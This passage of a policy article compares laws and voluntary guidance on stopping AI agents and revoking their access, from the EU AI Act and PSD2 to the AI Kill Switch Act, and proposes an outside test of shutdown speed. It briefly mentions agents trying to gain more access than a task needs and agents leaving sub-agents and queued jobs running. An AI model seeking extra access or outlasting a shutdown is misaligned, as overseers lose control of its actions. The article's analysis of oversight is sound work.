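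These recommendations have no legal force, and California has no such power. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but Congress might limit what they can do. Broadband Breakfast reports that the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from adding new duties on third-party audits and incident reporting. A later outline from one of its sponsors would let states keep stricter rules.

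### Voluntary guidance

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on AI agents in August 2026. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, the NCSC warns that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough. An organization may also have to restrict the agent's network access and cut its links to the machines that run the model. The NCSC also recommends giving an agent access only to what its task needs and watching for attempts to gain more.

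This document treats the agent, its model and its connections as separate things to stop, which matches how assistants work more closely than most of the legal texts do. In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also issued voluntary guidance on halting agents. Neither document gives users an enforceable right.

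| Rule | Who can stop or withdraw what | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An overseer can interrupt a high-risk system | No time stated | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 7(3) | Anyone can withdraw consent to the use of their data | At any time, but with no deadline for the effect | In force |
| PSD2 | A bank customer can withdraw consent to a payment | Until the order is irrevocable | In force |
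| EU Payment Services Regulation | A bank customer could cut off a company's access on a dashboard | The company would learn of it in real time | Duties don't apply yet |
| CFPB rule on account data | A bank customer could revoke a company's access | No time in seconds; unrenewed access ends after a year | Enforcement barred by a court in October 2025, pending revision |
| Regulation E | An American bank customer can stop a recurring transfer | With three business days' notice | In force |
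| China's rules on human-like services | A user can leave, and staff take over in a crisis | Promptly, according to the draft | In force since July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a company to halt a model | As soon as practicable | In a House committee |
| Senate bill of September | An "emergency button" would help shut down AI systems | Not known | Not law |
| California's recommendations | The state could order a developer to halt a model | Immediately | No legal force |
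| NCSC guidance; NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Organizations can halt their own agents | No binding time | Voluntary |

### What the household can demand today

Suppose the family lives in the EU and wants its assistant out of its mailbox and its bank account tonight. The law in force gives it claims against several companies:

- If the provider relies on consent, it must accept a withdrawal that is as easy as the original agreement and then stop the processing concerned. The family can also ask for a copy of its data and, in many cases, for its erasure.
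- The bank must let the family report unauthorized use of its card at any hour and, after such a report, prevent further use. It must also honour a timely cancellation of a scheduled payment.
- An online shop must usually take back goods that the assistant ordered if the family withdraws within 14 days of delivery. Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required shops that sell through a website or app to provide a withdrawal function there. The right doesn't cover a hotel room for fixed dates or a train ticket.

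A payment to the wrong plumber is a harder case because the bank may treat it as authorized and refuse a refund. The family had given the assistant permission to pay, and the assistant used valid credentials. PSD2, which dates from 2015, doesn't specify how to treat software that misinterprets its instructions.

The family can't invoke Article 14 to demand a Stop button. It also has no general right to a revocation that takes effect within a set number of seconds, a list of the sub-agents and queued jobs the assistant has created, or proof that every connected service now refuses the assistant's requests. Whether the family gets any of these depends on what the provider and the services choose to offer and what their contracts promise.

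### A duty to have a button and a duty to show that it works

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to halt their models. The bill doesn't require them to test this capability regularly, and the department must verify compliance only after it has issued an order and the company has confirmed it. The standards for shutting a system down would be voluntary. Any non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders might never learn how well a shutdown had worked.

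Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a related objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects companies to meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion.

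The objection about speed is strong. Even OpenAI's own staff took hours to end the September training run after the alert. A department that must first establish that an incident has occurred, and then consult two other officials, will seldom be faster. But the bill would also make companies build the controls in advance. A company can't improvise a way to suspend one account in an emergency, but if it already has one, it can use it without waiting for an order.

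Thierer's point about minimum standards is weaker as an argument against any duty. It applies to a standard that asks only whether a control exists. If the standard instead set a maximum time between the order and the last effect, and someone outside the company measured it, a company could meet the minimum only by having a control that works. For an assistant, such a test could have these steps:

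1. Testers set up accounts with a practice mailbox and a practice bank, so that no real user is affected.
2. They order a stop or a revocation at random moments, including while a tool is running.
3. They count every deletion and payment that arrives afterwards, and record when the last one came.
4. They repeat the test with part of the system cut off, since receiving an order isn't the same as enforcing it.

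Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", not merely that it has a button. But for most of the listed purposes, providers will assess their own compliance. California's proposal for independent verification is stronger on this point, but auditors may depend on the companies they audit. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of the auditing organization METR as saying that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The panel therefore suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, and that the state should be able to revoke the licences of auditors who aren't independent enough.

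Even a well-tested shutdown of a frontier model would leave the household's problem mostly unsolved. Testing would confirm that the provider can shut down the model, but not that the Disconnect button in the family's app revokes the permission at Google or that a refused payment never reaches the bank. The proposals are meant to prevent catastrophes, and their thresholds are set accordingly. A legislator who wanted to protect ordinary users could start with the GDPR's principle that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and add a time limit and a duty to report which actions can no longer be stopped.
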